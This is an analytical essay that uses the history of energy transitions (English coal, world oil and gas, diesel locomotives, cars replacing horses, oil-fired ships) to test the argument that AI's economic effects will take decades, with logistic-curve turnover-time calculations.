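# Historical energy transitions as evidence about the speed of technological change and of AI

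## The argument and how a transition's length is measured

An energy transition is a change in the state of an energy system, which historians usually track by the share that a fuel or type of machine holds. Over the past two centuries, the world has gone from wood to coal, from coal to oil and natural gas, and from steam power to electricity. Each change took decades. Climate planners study these transitions to judge how soon wind and solar power could displace fossil fuels. Some writers infer from the same record that artificial intelligence (AI) will also need decades to change the economy, however quickly the software improves.

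That inference uses energy transitions as a reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws a forecast for a new one. Set out in steps, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past energy transitions took decades.
2. They took decades for reasons common to all fundamental technologies.
3. AI is a fundamental technology.
4. So AI's system-wide effects will take decades.

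Economists' nearest term for a "fundamental" technology is general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. The conclusion concerns system-wide change, which is how far firms and households reorganise production around a technology. Capability (what the technology can do) and adoption (how many use it) can move much faster. Every office in a country could have a chatbot before any had reorganised its work around one, so a steep rise in AI's user numbers would not by itself refute the conclusion.

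Dates and market shares for coal, oil, gas and electric motors can show whether past transitions took decades, but they reveal very little about why. Testing the claim that transitions were slow for common reasons requires comparing slow cases with fast ones to see what differed. Because that claim covers all fundamental technologies, a single one that transformed an economy in a few years would refute it. A defender could make a weaker claim, such as that transitions are slow wherever they need costly, long-lived equipment. The argument would then apply to AI only if AI needs such equipment as well as being fundamental, and the relevant evidence would be figures on AI's spread and on its chips, buildings and power supply.

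### Four researchers and their reasons

Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist at the University of Manitoba, argues that energy transitions are inherently slow. He made the case for general readers in *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* (Scientific American, 2014). Arnulf Grubler, of Yale and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, studies diffusion, the spread of a technology among those who could use it. Roger Fouquet, an economist, reconstructs past transitions sector by sector and service by service, and his *The slow search for solutions* covers 1500 to 1920. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy scholar at Aarhus and Sussex when he entered the debate, collected cases of fast change. His *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016) concludes that those who think transitions are slow and those who think they can be fast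 are both partly right.

Smil argues that a new energy source needs so much investment and infrastructure that it takes two to three generations, or 50 to 75 years, to capture a large share of the world market. He is impressed that coal, oil and gas rose at a similar pace even though they required quite different production methods, distribution channels and engines. This similarity is evidence for a common cause, but it comes from only three cases, all of them global transitions to fuels. Smil himself warns that three sequences "do not dictate the tempo" of later transitions.

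*Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grubler, Wilson and Nemet's reply to Sovacool, gives a fuller list of reasons why some transitions are slow. In their account, slow transitions change many technologies, infrastructures and institutions at once, involve a long period of testing new concepts, and require expensive large-scale equipment whose benefits arrive late or go to someone other than the buyer. Much of this list is covered by two terms: capital intensity, the amount that must be invested in equipment per unit of output, and complementary change, the other changes in buildings, skills, organisation or law that a technology needs before it brings its benefits. None of these reasons is specific to energy, which helps the argument about AI. However, none applies to every technology, and Grubler and colleagues use the same list to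 explain why some transitions are fast.

### What to count, and from when

A historian can measure an energy transition by counting fuels, machines or services. Counting fuels means measuring primary energy, which is energy as found in nature (wood, coal, oil, falling water). Counting machines means counting prime movers, the devices that turn an energy source into motion, such as steam engines and turbines. Counting services means measuring what people finally get, such as hours of light in a house, regardless of which lamp or fuel provides them.

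These choices change the date of a transition. Smil dates the point when fossil fuels overtook wood and charcoal in the United States to 1885. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) compares fossil fuels, hydroelectricity and nuclear power with a wider group of old sources, including feed for working animals and the direct use of wind and water, and puts the halfway mark shortly before 1900. The two measure nearly the same crossover, but including animal feed moves it a decade or so later. The date also depends on the country. Fossil fuels passed wood in France in 1875 but in India only in the late 1970s, and a world figure combines these different histories.

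The choice of starting date matters even more. Coal reached a quarter of world energy in the 1870s. Smil counts from when a fuel has 5% of the market, which for coal was around 1840, so he gets 35 years. Sovacool points out that coal reached the same milestone more than 500 years after the first commercial coal mines opened in England. American oil took about 80 years to reach a 25% share, but most of that growth, from 2.4% to 24%, came between 1900 and 1925. These cases support Sovacool's remark that a transition's speed can depend on "what or when one counts".

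Much of the disagreement comes from the formative phase, the period of trial and refinement between a technology's first commercial use and its rapid growth. Nuno Bento and Charlie Wilson, whose work Grubler and colleagues report, end the phase when 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology. They found that it lasted 22 years on average for 16 energy technologies. Fouquet's averages are longer because he starts from the invention. He finds more than 100 years of innovation, followed by nearly 50 of diffusion. A count that begins at 5% leaves out the formative phase, as does one that begins when a country imports a technology that others have spent decades improving. The second omission is one of Grubler's main complaints about the fast cases.

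### The logistic curve and the turnover time

To compare cases with different thresholds one needs a common unit. Market shares tend to trace an S over time, slow at first, then steep, then slow again as the technology runs out of users to win. The usual formula for the S is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here s is the share at time t, t0 is the date at which the share reaches 50%, and r sets the steepness. Divide the share the new technology has by the share it lacks, and the formula simplifies to

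s / (1 − s) = e^(r(t − t0))

The left-hand side is the odds. Its logarithm rises by r every year, so an S-curve becomes a straight line when the odds are plotted on a logarithmic scale. J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry based a model of technological substitution on this in 1971, and Nakicenovic used it to plot American fuels, ships and cars.

At a 10% share the odds are 1/9, and at 90% they are 9. To get from one to the other the odds must grow 81-fold, which takes ln 81 / r years, or about 4.4/r. This is the turnover time, written Δt: the years a new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final share. If r is 0.1, Δt is 44 years. Going from 1% to 50% takes nearly as long, because the odds then grow 99-fold, and ln 99 / r is about 4.6/r. (Grubler and colleagues treat the two spans as identical. They differ by less than 5%, which no historical data set could detect.)

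The same arithmetic converts any pair of thresholds into a turnover time, provided that the curve fits and the final share is 100%.

| Share at start and end | Years on the curve | Multiply by this to get Δt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 4.39/r | 1.00 |
| 1% to 50% | 4.60/r | 0.96 |
| 1% to 25% | 3.50/r | 1.26 |
| 5% to 25% | 1.85/r | 2.38 |
| 5% to 50% | 2.94/r | 1.49 |
| 10% to 50% | 2.20/r | 2.00 |
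| 1% to 99% | 9.19/r | 0.48 |

By Smil's count, coal rose from 5% of world fuel around 1840 to 50% in 1900. The odds went from 1/19 to 1 in 60 years, so r is ln 19 / 60, or 0.049, and Δt, the time from 10% to 90%, is about 90 years. Smil's intermediate dates give the same result: coal reached 10% in 1855, 45 years before it reached 50%, and doubling that gives 90. The "50 to 60 years" in Smil's article and the 90-year turnover time therefore describe the same transition, measured between different shares. Comparing his 60 years with another technology's Δt would make coal's transition look a third shorter than it was.

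The turnover time depends on the final share assumed. Coal peaked at about 55% of world fuel in the 1910s. If 55% is the ceiling, then 5% and 50% of the market are roughly the 10% and 90% points of coal's rise, and the turnover time falls from 90 years to about 57. Both figures are defensible. The 90-year figure takes the pace at which coal was replacing older fuels and extends it to a complete takeover, which never happened. The 57-year figure measures coal's rise relative to the share it actually reached. Nobody can choose between such figures for a technology that is still growing, because its ceiling is unknown.

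The conversion also settles a small disagreement about thresholds. Sovacool timed his fast cases from 1% to 25% of the market, and Grubler and colleagues object that older studies measure to 50%, so his times need doubling. They are right that the two sets of times aren't directly comparable, but doubling is too large a correction on the logistic curve. Growth is fastest around the middle, so going from 25% to 50% adds only about 30% to the time from 1% to 25%. Sovacool's slowest case, home air conditioning in the United States, took 16 years from 1947 to reach 25%. Doubling gives 32 years to reach 50%, while the logistic curve gives 21. By 1973, after 26 years, 49% of single-family homes had air conditioning, though single-family homes are not quite the population he started with.

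### Stock and flow

The stock is all the equipment in use, and the flow is what people buy or retire each year. The flow can change suddenly, but the stock can change only as fast as people retire old equipment and buy new equipment.

The gap is widest for catalytic converters in American cars. Emission rules made converters a practical necessity for new cars in 1975, and within a year nearly all new cars had one, but the cars already on the road did not. Grubler and colleagues give ten years for 80% of the fleet and twenty for 98%. These percentages match the spans from 10% to 90% and from 1% to 99%, so the figures probably describe the fitted curve rather than years counted from the rule. Nakicenovic, their source, reports that half of all cars had the equipment by 1980 and expected it to be almost universal by 1990. An American car lasted about ten years, so roughly a tenth of the fleet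 was replaced annually, and reaching half of it took about five years even though buyers had no choice. Changing the fleet much faster would have required scrapping working cars.

When adoption is voluntary, the curves for new units and units in use are closer together. Cars made up half of American road-vehicle production in 1914, with buggies making up the other half. By 1917 cars were half of the vehicles in use, counting each non-farm horse or mule as one vehicle. In Brazil, flex-fuel cars, which burn any mixture of petrol and ethanol, reached 90% of new car sales by 2009. A year later they were 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Brazil's transition could therefore be called finished, half-finished or early, depending on whether it is measured by sales, registered cars or energy use.

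Equipment's lifespan limits how quickly a stock of it can be replaced, unless owners are willing to write off machines that still work. Smil observes that China expected the coal-fired plants it built between 2001 and 2010 to run for at least 30 years, and he doubts that any country will abandon such an investment. If a stock like that is not growing, its owners replace about a thirtieth of it each year. Growth loosens the constraint because the new technology can meet new demand without anyone retiring old equipment.

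When historians lack stock figures, they often use a flow instead. Grubler and colleagues, for example, accept annual coal consumption as a rough measure of the stock of furnaces, boilers and locomotives that burned the coal. Annual sales of a new machine would be a much worse measure of how many are in use. In AI, annual chip shipments (a flow) can double while the number of chips at work in data centres (a stock) is still small.

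### How far the curve can carry a forecast

S-curves also describe growth outside energy. Grubler opens one essay with the Cistercian monks, who founded their first abbey in 1098 and eventually had some 740 monasteries, about 80% of them founded within a century. He claims that the pattern of slow start, acceleration and slowing does not vary across centuries, cultures or artifacts. This shared shape does not by itself support the premise about common reasons, because the argument about AI needs a shared speed. The formula leaves r free, so a technology with a turnover time of two years can fit an S-curve as well as one with a turnover time of eighty years.

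Growth does not always follow an S-curve. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, studied wind and solar power country by country. They found erratic early growth, a brief acceleration that ended at around 3% of electricity generation, and then a long, fairly steady climb in pulses. A Δt fitted to the early years of such a path would be badly misleading. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues more generally that S-curves are empirical regularities, not causes or laws, and warns against treating stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable.

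Grubler and colleagues also point out a selection problem, drawing on the sociologist Everett Rogers, which is that researchers mostly study technologies that succeeded. A set of completed transitions leaves out technologies that stalled early, so it can help estimate how long a successful technology takes to spread, but not how likely a technology is to succeed.

Forecasting from an unfinished curve is even harder. In 1986 Nakicenovic's curves projected that natural gas would be the dominant American energy source after the 1980s, but in 2014 Smil still described the country's move to gas as under way. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives a general reason for such misses. A logistic curve can fit past data well and still predict poorly unless the data extend past the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Universality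 and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), they offer a method that they say can forecast any technology on an S-curve with known accuracy. Their median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, but even with decades of deployment data, the 90% interval runs from 18 to 290, a sixteenfold range.

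## From wood to coal

England was the first country to run mainly on coal, and the change took nearly three centuries. *Energy Transitions in History* (2013), by the economic historian Robert Allen, gives coal's share of the energy used in England and Wales at four dates, counting both fuel and the muscle power of people and animals.

| Year | Coal's share of energy |
|---|---|
| 1560 | 10% |
| 1660 | 35% |
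| 1760 | 64% |
| 1860 | 93% |

A logistic curve through these points reaches 90% around 1840. The turnover time (the years from 10% to 90%) was therefore about 280 years, compared with about 90 years for coal worldwide. Much of the change came before the Industrial Revolution. In 1760, its usual start date, coal already supplied almost two-thirds of the country's energy.

Historians disagree about when coal passed firewood. Warde (2025), in *The rise of coal*, puts it in the 1660s and 1670s. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a blog post that plots estimates from the historian E. A. Wrigley, puts it in the early seventeenth century. Wood use is harder to measure than coal use. Researchers at Cambridge worked out how much the country's woods, hedges and pollarded trees (whose branches people cut and let regrow) could yield in a year, which is not quite the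 same as how much people burned. A disagreement of around fifty years would matter a great deal for most modern transitions, but it matters little for one that took 280 years.

The 280 years follow from the growth rates of the two fuels. Between 1560 and 1800 coal use grew by about 1.7% a year, according to the estimates plotted in Soft Machines, while the wood supply grew by around 0.1% a year, according to Warde. The ratio of coal to wood therefore rose by about 1.6% a year. At that rate, coal needs some 275 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the combined total. Coal use grew more than fiftyfold over the period, but coal still took that long to displace wood because 1.7% a year is slow growth for a new technology. The reasons for this slow growth differ between uses of coal.

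### Why home heating took two centuries

Wood was the main household fuel in fourteenth- and fifteenth-century England, and homes moved to coal over the next two centuries, according to Visualizing Energy's *The price of household heating in England, 1300-2000*, which charts Fouquet's data. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also cites Fouquet and says the transition took more than 200 years. The change was oddly slow, given that coal cost about half as much as wood fuel.

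Households switched from wood to coal because coal was cheaper, and it became cheaper at different times in different places. Warde rejects the older explanation that England ran out of wood and had no choice. Woods already covered only about 15% of England and Wales at the time of the Domesday survey in 1086, and later clearances reduced that share by perhaps a few percentage points. Much firewood came from hedges anyway. The wood supply rose slowly until the middle of the eighteenth century, by which time the country was burning more than twice as much coal as wood.

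Transport costs determined where coal replaced wood. Both fuels are heavy, so transport made up most of the price of either once it had moved any distance. Heat was cheaper to move as coal, because a wagonload of coal held much more of it than a wagonload of firewood, which is partly air and water. Coal was also cheaper to produce, because a miner could work most of the year and cut more fuel per hour than a woodcutter, who worked while the trees were dormant and then had to let the wood dry for months. But these advantages disappeared a short way from the nearest port or river. By the second half of the seventeenth century, places with good transport links to a coalfield burned mainly coal, while places beyond the waterways burned mainly wood. That boundary stayed roughly where it was until the canal network expanded on a large scale.

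Land rents pushed up the price of wood. Woodland took up land that farmers could otherwise rent, so when food prices rose, owners either cleared their woods or needed a higher price for the timber. A coal mine used little surface land and earned far more rent than a field. In London, where buyers could choose between the fuels, wood prices rose faster than coal prices in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries.

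Houses were a further obstacle. Coal is harder to light than wood and harder to keep burning, and it needs a draught, which a chimney provides. From the second half of the sixteenth century, what historians call the "great rebuilding" put chimneys into many more English homes, but a chimney that suited a log fire did not suit coal especially well. According to Allen, as summarised in the Environment & Society Portal's *Histories of Transitions*, coal required a new style of house and new family habits. Largely forgotten builders narrowed the flues, hung hoods over the fire to catch the smoke and enclosed the burning coal in metal. This is a clear case of complementary change, and it was slow because people rarely rebuild a house just to change its fireplace.

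Warde gives housing less weight. People could burn coal without a chimney, and their dislike of the smoke seems to have faded fairly soon. The geography of fuel use supports his view. If unsuitable houses had been the main obstacle, wood should have remained the main fuel for a long time even in towns beside the mines and ports, but coal had replaced it there by the later seventeenth century. Rebuilding could explain perhaps a century of delay in those towns, but not why inland villages were still burning wood long afterwards.

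Income also affected which fuel people burned. The rich could afford to keep burning some wood and often mixed it with coal. Poor country people had little cash but plenty of time to gather sticks, peat or turf for free. Industrial workers, who were paid for their hours, bought coal.

After the reign of Charles II, which ended in 1685, coal's share kept rising for a different reason. Population and industry grew faster in the regions that already burned coal, partly because fuel was cheap there. Textile work, for instance, meant sitting still indoors all year, and cheap coal kept the workers warm. A good part of the rise in the national share after 1660 therefore happened without anyone switching fuels. A share that rises because coal towns outgrow wood-burning villages mostly measures population growth, so it is weak evidence of how long a household takes to adopt something useful once it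 can buy it.

### Iron and steam

Ironmasters could not switch to coal as easily as households did. Brewers and salt-makers only had to heat a vessel, and both trades became large users of coal. In a blast furnace the fuel lies against the ore, so impurities in the fuel get into the metal. Such impurities made coal unusable for some important metal processes until late in the eighteenth century, as Warde notes, and smelters went on using charcoal. The remedy was coke, which is coal baked beforehand to drive off the impurities, along with changes in how furnaces and forges worked. The delay came from the impurities rather than from chimneys or canals, so even an ironworks next to a coal mine could be unable to use its coal.

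The first commercial steam engines pumped water out of mines, and for a long time engines had no other use. English coal seams lie close to the surface, so flooding became a serious problem only in the eighteenth century, as miners dug deeper. The early engines burned so much fuel that they were economical only at coal mines, where coal cost almost nothing. Mill owners had no reason to buy one until engineers had made engines far more efficient and adapted them to turn a shaft. Even then, a mill on a good stream already had a water wheel, which needed no fuel. Steam did not overtake water as a source of power for British industry until well into the nineteenth century, more than a hundred years after the first mine engines.

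By then coal had almost replaced wood. At the start of the nineteenth century the country burned about ten times as much coal as wood, so Soft Machines attributes England's early transition to demand for heat, with steam engines playing little part. Afterwards the technologies that used coal helped one another grow. Engines drained the mines, ironworks supplied the engines, and both added to the demand for coal. Kander, Malanima and Warde compare England with Sweden in *Energy transitions in Europe 1600-2000* and recommend modelling this kind of growth as a "development block", a set of technologies that expand together because each meets a need of the others.

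England's shift from wood to coal seems to weaken the premise that transitions are slow for common reasons. Transport and housing delayed the use of coal for heating, a chemical problem delayed its use in ironmaking, and the engine's high fuel consumption delayed steam power. All three needed long trial and refinement, or changes in the things around them, but that description is general enough to fit nearly any invention, including those that spread quickly. Forecasting from it would require knowing how long refinement takes in the new case, and the three English cases don't provide a common figure.

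### Fouquet's history of energy services

Fouquet's *The slow search for solutions* divides Britain's move to fossil fuels between 1500 and 1920 into the services that people wanted (heating, power, transport and light) in each sector of the economy. Each service has its own transition, with its own date and speed. Across these transitions, the whole chain of innovation took more than 100 years on average, and diffusion took nearly 50.

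Individual transitions varied widely around these averages. *World Economic History Congress* (2009), a notice from the Basque research centre BC3 about the congress where Fouquet presented the paper, describes transitions that began at different times and went at different rates, some delayed by decades or even centuries because of unsolved technical or institutional problems. Home heating, at over 200 years, is near the slow end. *Historical energy transitions* (Fouquet, 2016) found that the quickest transition within a single sector took thirty years, and that transitions involving every sector and service took much longer. The two figures may not cover the same stages. The heating figure probably includes part of the innovation chain, since 200 years for diffusion alone would be an extreme outlier beside an average of nearly 50.

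Fouquet also suggests why the chain is long. In most of his cases, the new fuel or machine provided a familiar service more easily, cleanly or flexibly, but at a higher price. A small group of buyers paid extra, and makers refined the product for them until it was cheap enough for everyone else. Household coal fits this explanation poorly, since it was dirtier than wood and people bought it because it was cheap. Where the explanation fits, it implies that the wait for a mass market depends on how fast makers can cut costs. That speed varies greatly between technologies, and Fouquet's average of a hundred years reflects the methods of engineers who mostly worked before modern science or large research budgets.

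His evidence also comes from the United Kingdom, the first country to make the change. British inventors and builders had to work out for themselves how to vent a coal fire, smelt with coke and build a steam engine efficient enough to be worth using away from coal mines. Countries that came later could buy or copy the results, so the time Britain took to get from invention to widespread use is a poor guide to how long they needed.

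### Did latecomers move faster?

The rest of the world still relied on plant fuels for most of the nineteenth century. Smil estimates in Scientific American that wood, charcoal and crop residues such as straw supplied 85% of the century's energy. By his dates, fossil fuels overtook wood in France in 1875, in the United States in 1885 and in Japan in 1901. The Soviet Union followed in 1930, China in 1965 and India in the late 1970s. England had passed the same point about 200 years before France and 300 before India, according to Warde's dates.

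These dates show the order in which countries changed, but not how fast each one changed. Measuring speed requires figures for the same country or region from at least two dates. The Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?* gives these for traditional biomass, such as firewood and dung. In India, traditional biomass fell from 42% of primary energy in 1990 to 12% in 2020, and in Southeast Asia it fell from 14% in 2000 to 3% in 2023. All other energy sources can be treated together as the new source, and their share converted to a turnover time.

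| Region | Share of the new sources | Implied turnover time |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (coal only) | 10% in 1560, 93% in 1860 | about 280 years |
| World (coal only) | 5% in 1840, 50% in 1900 | about 90 years |
| India | 58% in 1990, 88% in 2020 | about 80 years |
| Southeast Asia | 86% in 2000, 97% in 2023 | about 60 years |

The two Asian figures are rough because they rest on the late part of the curve, where small errors change the result a lot. If biomass in Southeast Asia had stood at 4% in 2023 instead of 3%, the result would be 74 years. The comparison with England is also inexact, because both Asian regions could turn to oil, gas and hydroelectricity as well as coal, and the English series includes muscle power. Still, the latecomers moved about three or four times as fast as England, a difference too large for these problems to explain. It is much less clear whether they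 moved faster than the world as a whole did in the nineteenth century. The world figure is itself a mixture, because it includes Britain, which had almost finished its transition by 1840.

Chatham House reports Grubler's finding that adoption passes from an innovating core to early and then late adopters, and that each phase has been getting shorter. Some changes within countries have been faster still. In China, 430 million people stopped cooking with traditional biomass between 2000 and 2020.

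The world's shift away from wood has slowed down. Coal took 60 years to go from 5% to 50% of the market. If wood had declined symmetrically, its share would have fallen to 5% in another 60 years, by about 1960, but it took at least twice that long. The Breakthrough Institute puts traditional biomass at just over half of world energy in 1900 and about 5% today, though another passage in the same article implies a figure closer to 12%. Roughly a billion poor people, living in places where the population has grown quickly, still depend on it because they have no access to modern fuels. The rest of the transition therefore depends much more on how fast incomes rise and supply networks reach people than on the fuels themselves.

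### The claim that no transition happened

Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian of technology, argues that the world has never made a transition from one energy source to another. In his view, coal was added to wood, whose use kept growing. He also stresses that energy sources depend on each other, as when coal mines consume timber.

There is good evidence for the argument that new energy sources only add to old ones, some of it from people who reject the conclusion. English wood supply rose for two centuries while coal was overtaking it. Warde reports that woods survived in South Yorkshire and the West Midlands because the mines needed pit props, rails and wagons. The Breakthrough Institute calls the "only additions" argument "narrowly true but broadly misleading", but accepts that the world burns as much biomass and as much coal as it ever has, and that rich countries burn almost as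 much wood as they did at their nineteenth-century peaks.

Its reply is that these totals hide the change in energy use per person. World population is about eight times what it was at the start of the industrial age and four times what it was in 1900. If biomass use was the same in 1900 as it is now, and its share of energy use fell from 50% to 5%, then total energy use grew tenfold and the average person burns a quarter as much biomass as in 1900. In rich countries, most wood fires are now a luxury. A household that heats with gas and lights a log fire at Christmas has changed its energy source, even if population growth keeps national wood use as high as it was.

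The national figures are the stronger part of the reply, although the article overstates one of them. It says that biomass has supplied less than 1% of primary energy in the United States and several other rich countries for many decades. Smil's figures in Scientific American put wood, mostly waste from lumbering, at about 2% of American energy in 2011, and liquid biofuels at another 2%. The claim can be true only of the traditional burning of wood in homes. Coal is an even clearer case of replacement. It supplied 93% of the energy of England and Wales in 1860 and supplies about 3% of Great Britain's today. Part of that fall, as the Breakthrough Institute concedes, came from moving steelmaking and other heavy industry abroad, largely to China, where the furnaces still burn coal. A fuel's share of a country's energy can therefore fall further than the country's dependence on it.

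Fressoz's measure is the right one for climate policy, because warming depends on the tonnes of carbon burned and a falling share does nothing to reduce them. It matters less for the argument about speed. If there has never been an energy transition, that argument can't rest on the premise that past transitions took decades. But it can rest on the premise that new energy sources took decades to grow large, and Fressoz does not dispute the dates of coal's growth. That is enough for the argument about AI, which concerns how long an economy takes to organise itself around a new technology. Steam-powered factories would have been just as important if every cottage in England had gone on burning wood.

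His objection does count against using the record to forecast how soon AI will make older tools and ways of working disappear. He holds that the old source may never disappear, while the share account has it disappearing country by country, over periods ranging from about 60 years in Southeast Asia to 280 in England. Anyone who takes a single "speed of energy transitions" from the history of coal has to explain which of those numbers applies.

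## From coal to oil and natural gas

Oil supplied 5% of the world's fuel energy by about 1915, some 75 years after coal had reached that share, and it overtook coal in 1964. Natural gas reached 5% in about 1930 and needed roughly 55 more years to reach 25%. These dates come from Smil's article in Scientific American. The turnover times in the table assume, like the 90 years for coal, a logistic curve that continues to 100%. (Coal comes out slightly lower here because the table uses only the first part of its rise.)

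| Fuel | Reached 5% of world fuel | Years from 5% to 25% | Implied turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 1840 | 35 | 83 years |
| Oil | about 1915 | 40 | 95 years |
| Natural gas | about 1930 | 55 | 131 years |

Oil's share grew at nearly the same pace as coal's, but gas took more than 1.5 times as long as coal to make the same gain, and its growth was slowing. If gas had kept up the pace of its first 40 years, when it went from 5% to 20%, it would have reached a third of the market around 1988. In 2014 Smil described it as still approaching that share. Gas may have been slower partly because the market was larger. The world burned about 20 times as much fossil fuel in 2012 as in the 1890s, so each percentage point of the market required far more wells, pipes and burners than it had during coal's rise.

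Smil nevertheless treats the three transitions as similar and attributes the similarity to the enormous investment that each fuel needed. He grants that three sequences do not establish a law, and he says that safe, inexpensive nuclear power or a cheap way to store wind and solar electricity could speed up the next transition.

Smil could have been more cautious, because the three sequences are not independent. Oil and gas grew in the same decades and the same world economy, and both competed with coal. Anything that slowed the replacement of coal-burning equipment would have held back both. The third sequence is also unfinished. When he wrote, gas had passed oil in only two major economies, the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United Kingdom in 1999.

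To see how long particular groups of users took to change fuels, one has to look at railways, roads and ships rather than world totals.

### Steam locomotives to diesel

Grubler and colleagues measured the share of rail traffic that each type of locomotive hauled. They found that newer types replaced steam with a turnover time of 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union. The halfway point was 1950 in the United States and 1960 in the Soviet Union. Private companies ran the American railways and a state ministry ran the Soviet ones, so the speed probably depended more on the machines than on who owned them.

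Railways could keep their track, bridges, stations and wagons when they switched from steam to diesel-electric locomotives, in which a diesel engine drives a generator. They had to build less for the new locomotives than they could abandon, because diesel-electrics did not need coaling towers, water tanks or roundhouses (the circular sheds that housed steam engines). The new locomotives also needed less maintenance, less fuel and smaller crews, as The Henry Ford's *Diesel-Electric Locomotives* explains. American railways bought 21,000 locomotives between 1945 and 1955, and 95% of them were diesel-electric.

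The mix of locomotives in service changed almost as abruptly as purchases did. The number of steam locomotives fell from 22,590 in 1951 to 6,266 in 1955, while the number of diesels rose from 19,014 to 26,563 (White 2025, *The Death Of Steam*). Railways therefore removed more than two steam locomotives for every diesel they added.

The 12-year figure leaves out a long formative phase. Railways were using diesels to move wagons around yards in the mid-1920s, but in 1941 diesels did only 12% of that work, 7.7% of passenger work and 0.2% of freight haulage. Most railway managers remained sceptical of diesels until the end of the Second World War. Counted from the first diesel yard engines, the change took about thirty years.

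Growth in traffic helped the Soviet railways move away from steam. The transport chapter of the country's statistical yearbook for 1970, *Транспорт и связь* ("Transport and Communications"), gives total rail freight and steam's share of it, which can be multiplied to find approximately how much freight steam hauled.

| Year | Steam's share of rail freight | All rail freight (billion tonne-km) | Hauled by steam (billion tonne-km) |
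|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 94.6% | 602 | about 570 |
| 1960 | 56.8% | 1,504 | about 850 |
| 1965 | 15.5% | 1,950 | about 300 |
| 1970 | 3.5% | 2,495 | about 90 |

Steam locomotives hauled about 50% more freight in 1960 than in 1950, even though their share of the total had fallen by almost 40 percentage points. During the 1950s the new locomotives mostly hauled additional freight, and the railways did not withdraw steam on a large scale until after 1960.

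Oil accounted for only about half of the change. By 1970 diesels hauled 47.8% of Soviet freight and electric locomotives 48.7%. Electric locomotives needed overhead wires or other supply equipment along the track, and the ministry extended its electrified lines from 3,000 km in 1950 to 33,900 km in 1970. These lines made up a quarter of the network but carried nearly half of the freight, so the ministry must have electrified its busiest lines first. Track electrification had a turnover time of 27 years, twice that of the locomotives, but by starting with the busy lines, planners could change how most freight moved long before they had electrified most of the track.

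### Horses to cars

Cars replaced horses on American roads with a turnover time of 12 years. Nakicenovic reports that the United States had four motor vehicles in use in 1895, 8,000 in 1900 and nearly half a million in 1910. By 1930 there were 23 million cars and only 300,000 horses and mules outside farming.

Early car buyers could use existing roads. Most rural roads were unpaved, so manufacturers gave the first cars the large spoked wheels, high clearance and wooden body of a horse-drawn buggy. About 8% of American roads had a hard surface in 1905, when there were fewer than 80,000 motor vehicles, so builders had laid those surfaces for horses. The share reached 10% around 1910, about half in the 1940s and 90% in the 1980s. The rise from 10% to 90% took about 75 years, six times as long as replacing the horses, which had gone from the roads before half the roads were surfaced.

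The 12-year figure is rough because Nakicenovic counts each horse as one vehicle, though many wagons needed more than one horse. It also leaves out farms, where 22 million draft animals worked in 1905. The 3.3 million that worked elsewhere were only about an eighth of the country's total.

Cars did not directly reduce the use of coal, because they replaced horses, which ran on animal feed. When historians count only fuels and leave out feed, cars raised oil's share by adding to the total. Nakicenovic describes a second phase after 1930, when cars had no more horses to replace and began to compete with railways for long journeys. The number of cars then grew much more slowly, along with the highways.

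### Coal-fired ships to oil

Shipowners could often switch from coal to oil without buying a new ship or even a new engine, because oil burners can heat a steamship's boiler as well as a coal fire can. Hansard (1926), the record of British parliamentary debates, notes that some oil-burning ships could readily go back to coal. Converting such a ship therefore carried little risk for its owner.

Oil also weighed less than coal for the same energy. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Marine Sales of International Marine Bunkers, 1925-2000* says that marine fuel oil held about 40% more energy per tonne than coal, and that a ship therefore needed 40% less fuel by weight. The second figure should be just under 30%, but even that saving left room for more cargo or a longer voyage.

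Shipping changed more slowly than the railways. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* puts the world's oil-burning ships at 1.72 million gross tons in 1914, about 4% of steamer tonnage. Papers Past's *The World's Shipping*, a newspaper report of the 1921 Lloyd's Register survey, puts the share of ships with oil-fired boilers at nearly a quarter that year. A later report of the same kind, Papers Past's *British Shipping*, says that coal fuelled 44% of the world's shipping in 1939 and 22% in 1949. Oil's rise from 4% in 1914 to 78% in 1949 implies a turnover time of about 35 years, though the surveys may have counted ships slightly differently.

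Ships switched from coal to oil fastest between 1914 and 1921, when the world's steamer fleet grew by more than a quarter, to 54 million tons. This growth gave owners many chances to choose oil for new ships. In the 1930s the Depression cut demand for shipping, so owners had less reason to order new ships.

Motor ships and oil-fired steamers made up 51% of the tonnage launched in Britain in 1929 (Hansard 1930), and by 1936 they already made up 46% of the whole British fleet (Hansard 1937). A new technology's share of the fleet normally lags well behind its share of new ships. Here the two were close, presumably because owners had converted many of their existing ships to oil.

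Shipowners needed oil in the ports where they called, and supplying it required a fleet of tankers. The world's tankers grew from 1.44 million gross tons in 1914 to 5.18 million in 1925, and a large fraction of them carried fuel for other ships. The earlier change from sail to steam had required new engines and often new hulls, and in the American merchant fleet it took almost a century.

### The system behind the machines

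Diesel locomotives and cars need fuel, and the system that supplied it took much longer to build than the vehicles did. Drillers had to find oil and sink wells, refiners had to split the oil into petrol, diesel and heavier fuels, and others had to lay pipelines and open filling stations. Once people wanted to drive long distances, cars also needed better roads.

A new fuel gains a large market only when there are machines to burn it, and those machines sell only where people can buy the fuel. Americans first used oil commercially in 1859, and it supplied 1% of the country's energy about two decades before the first American cars, so an oil industry already existed when motorists began to need petrol. Smil (2020) points out in *Energy Transitions* that without jet engines, people would use kerosene only for lighting.

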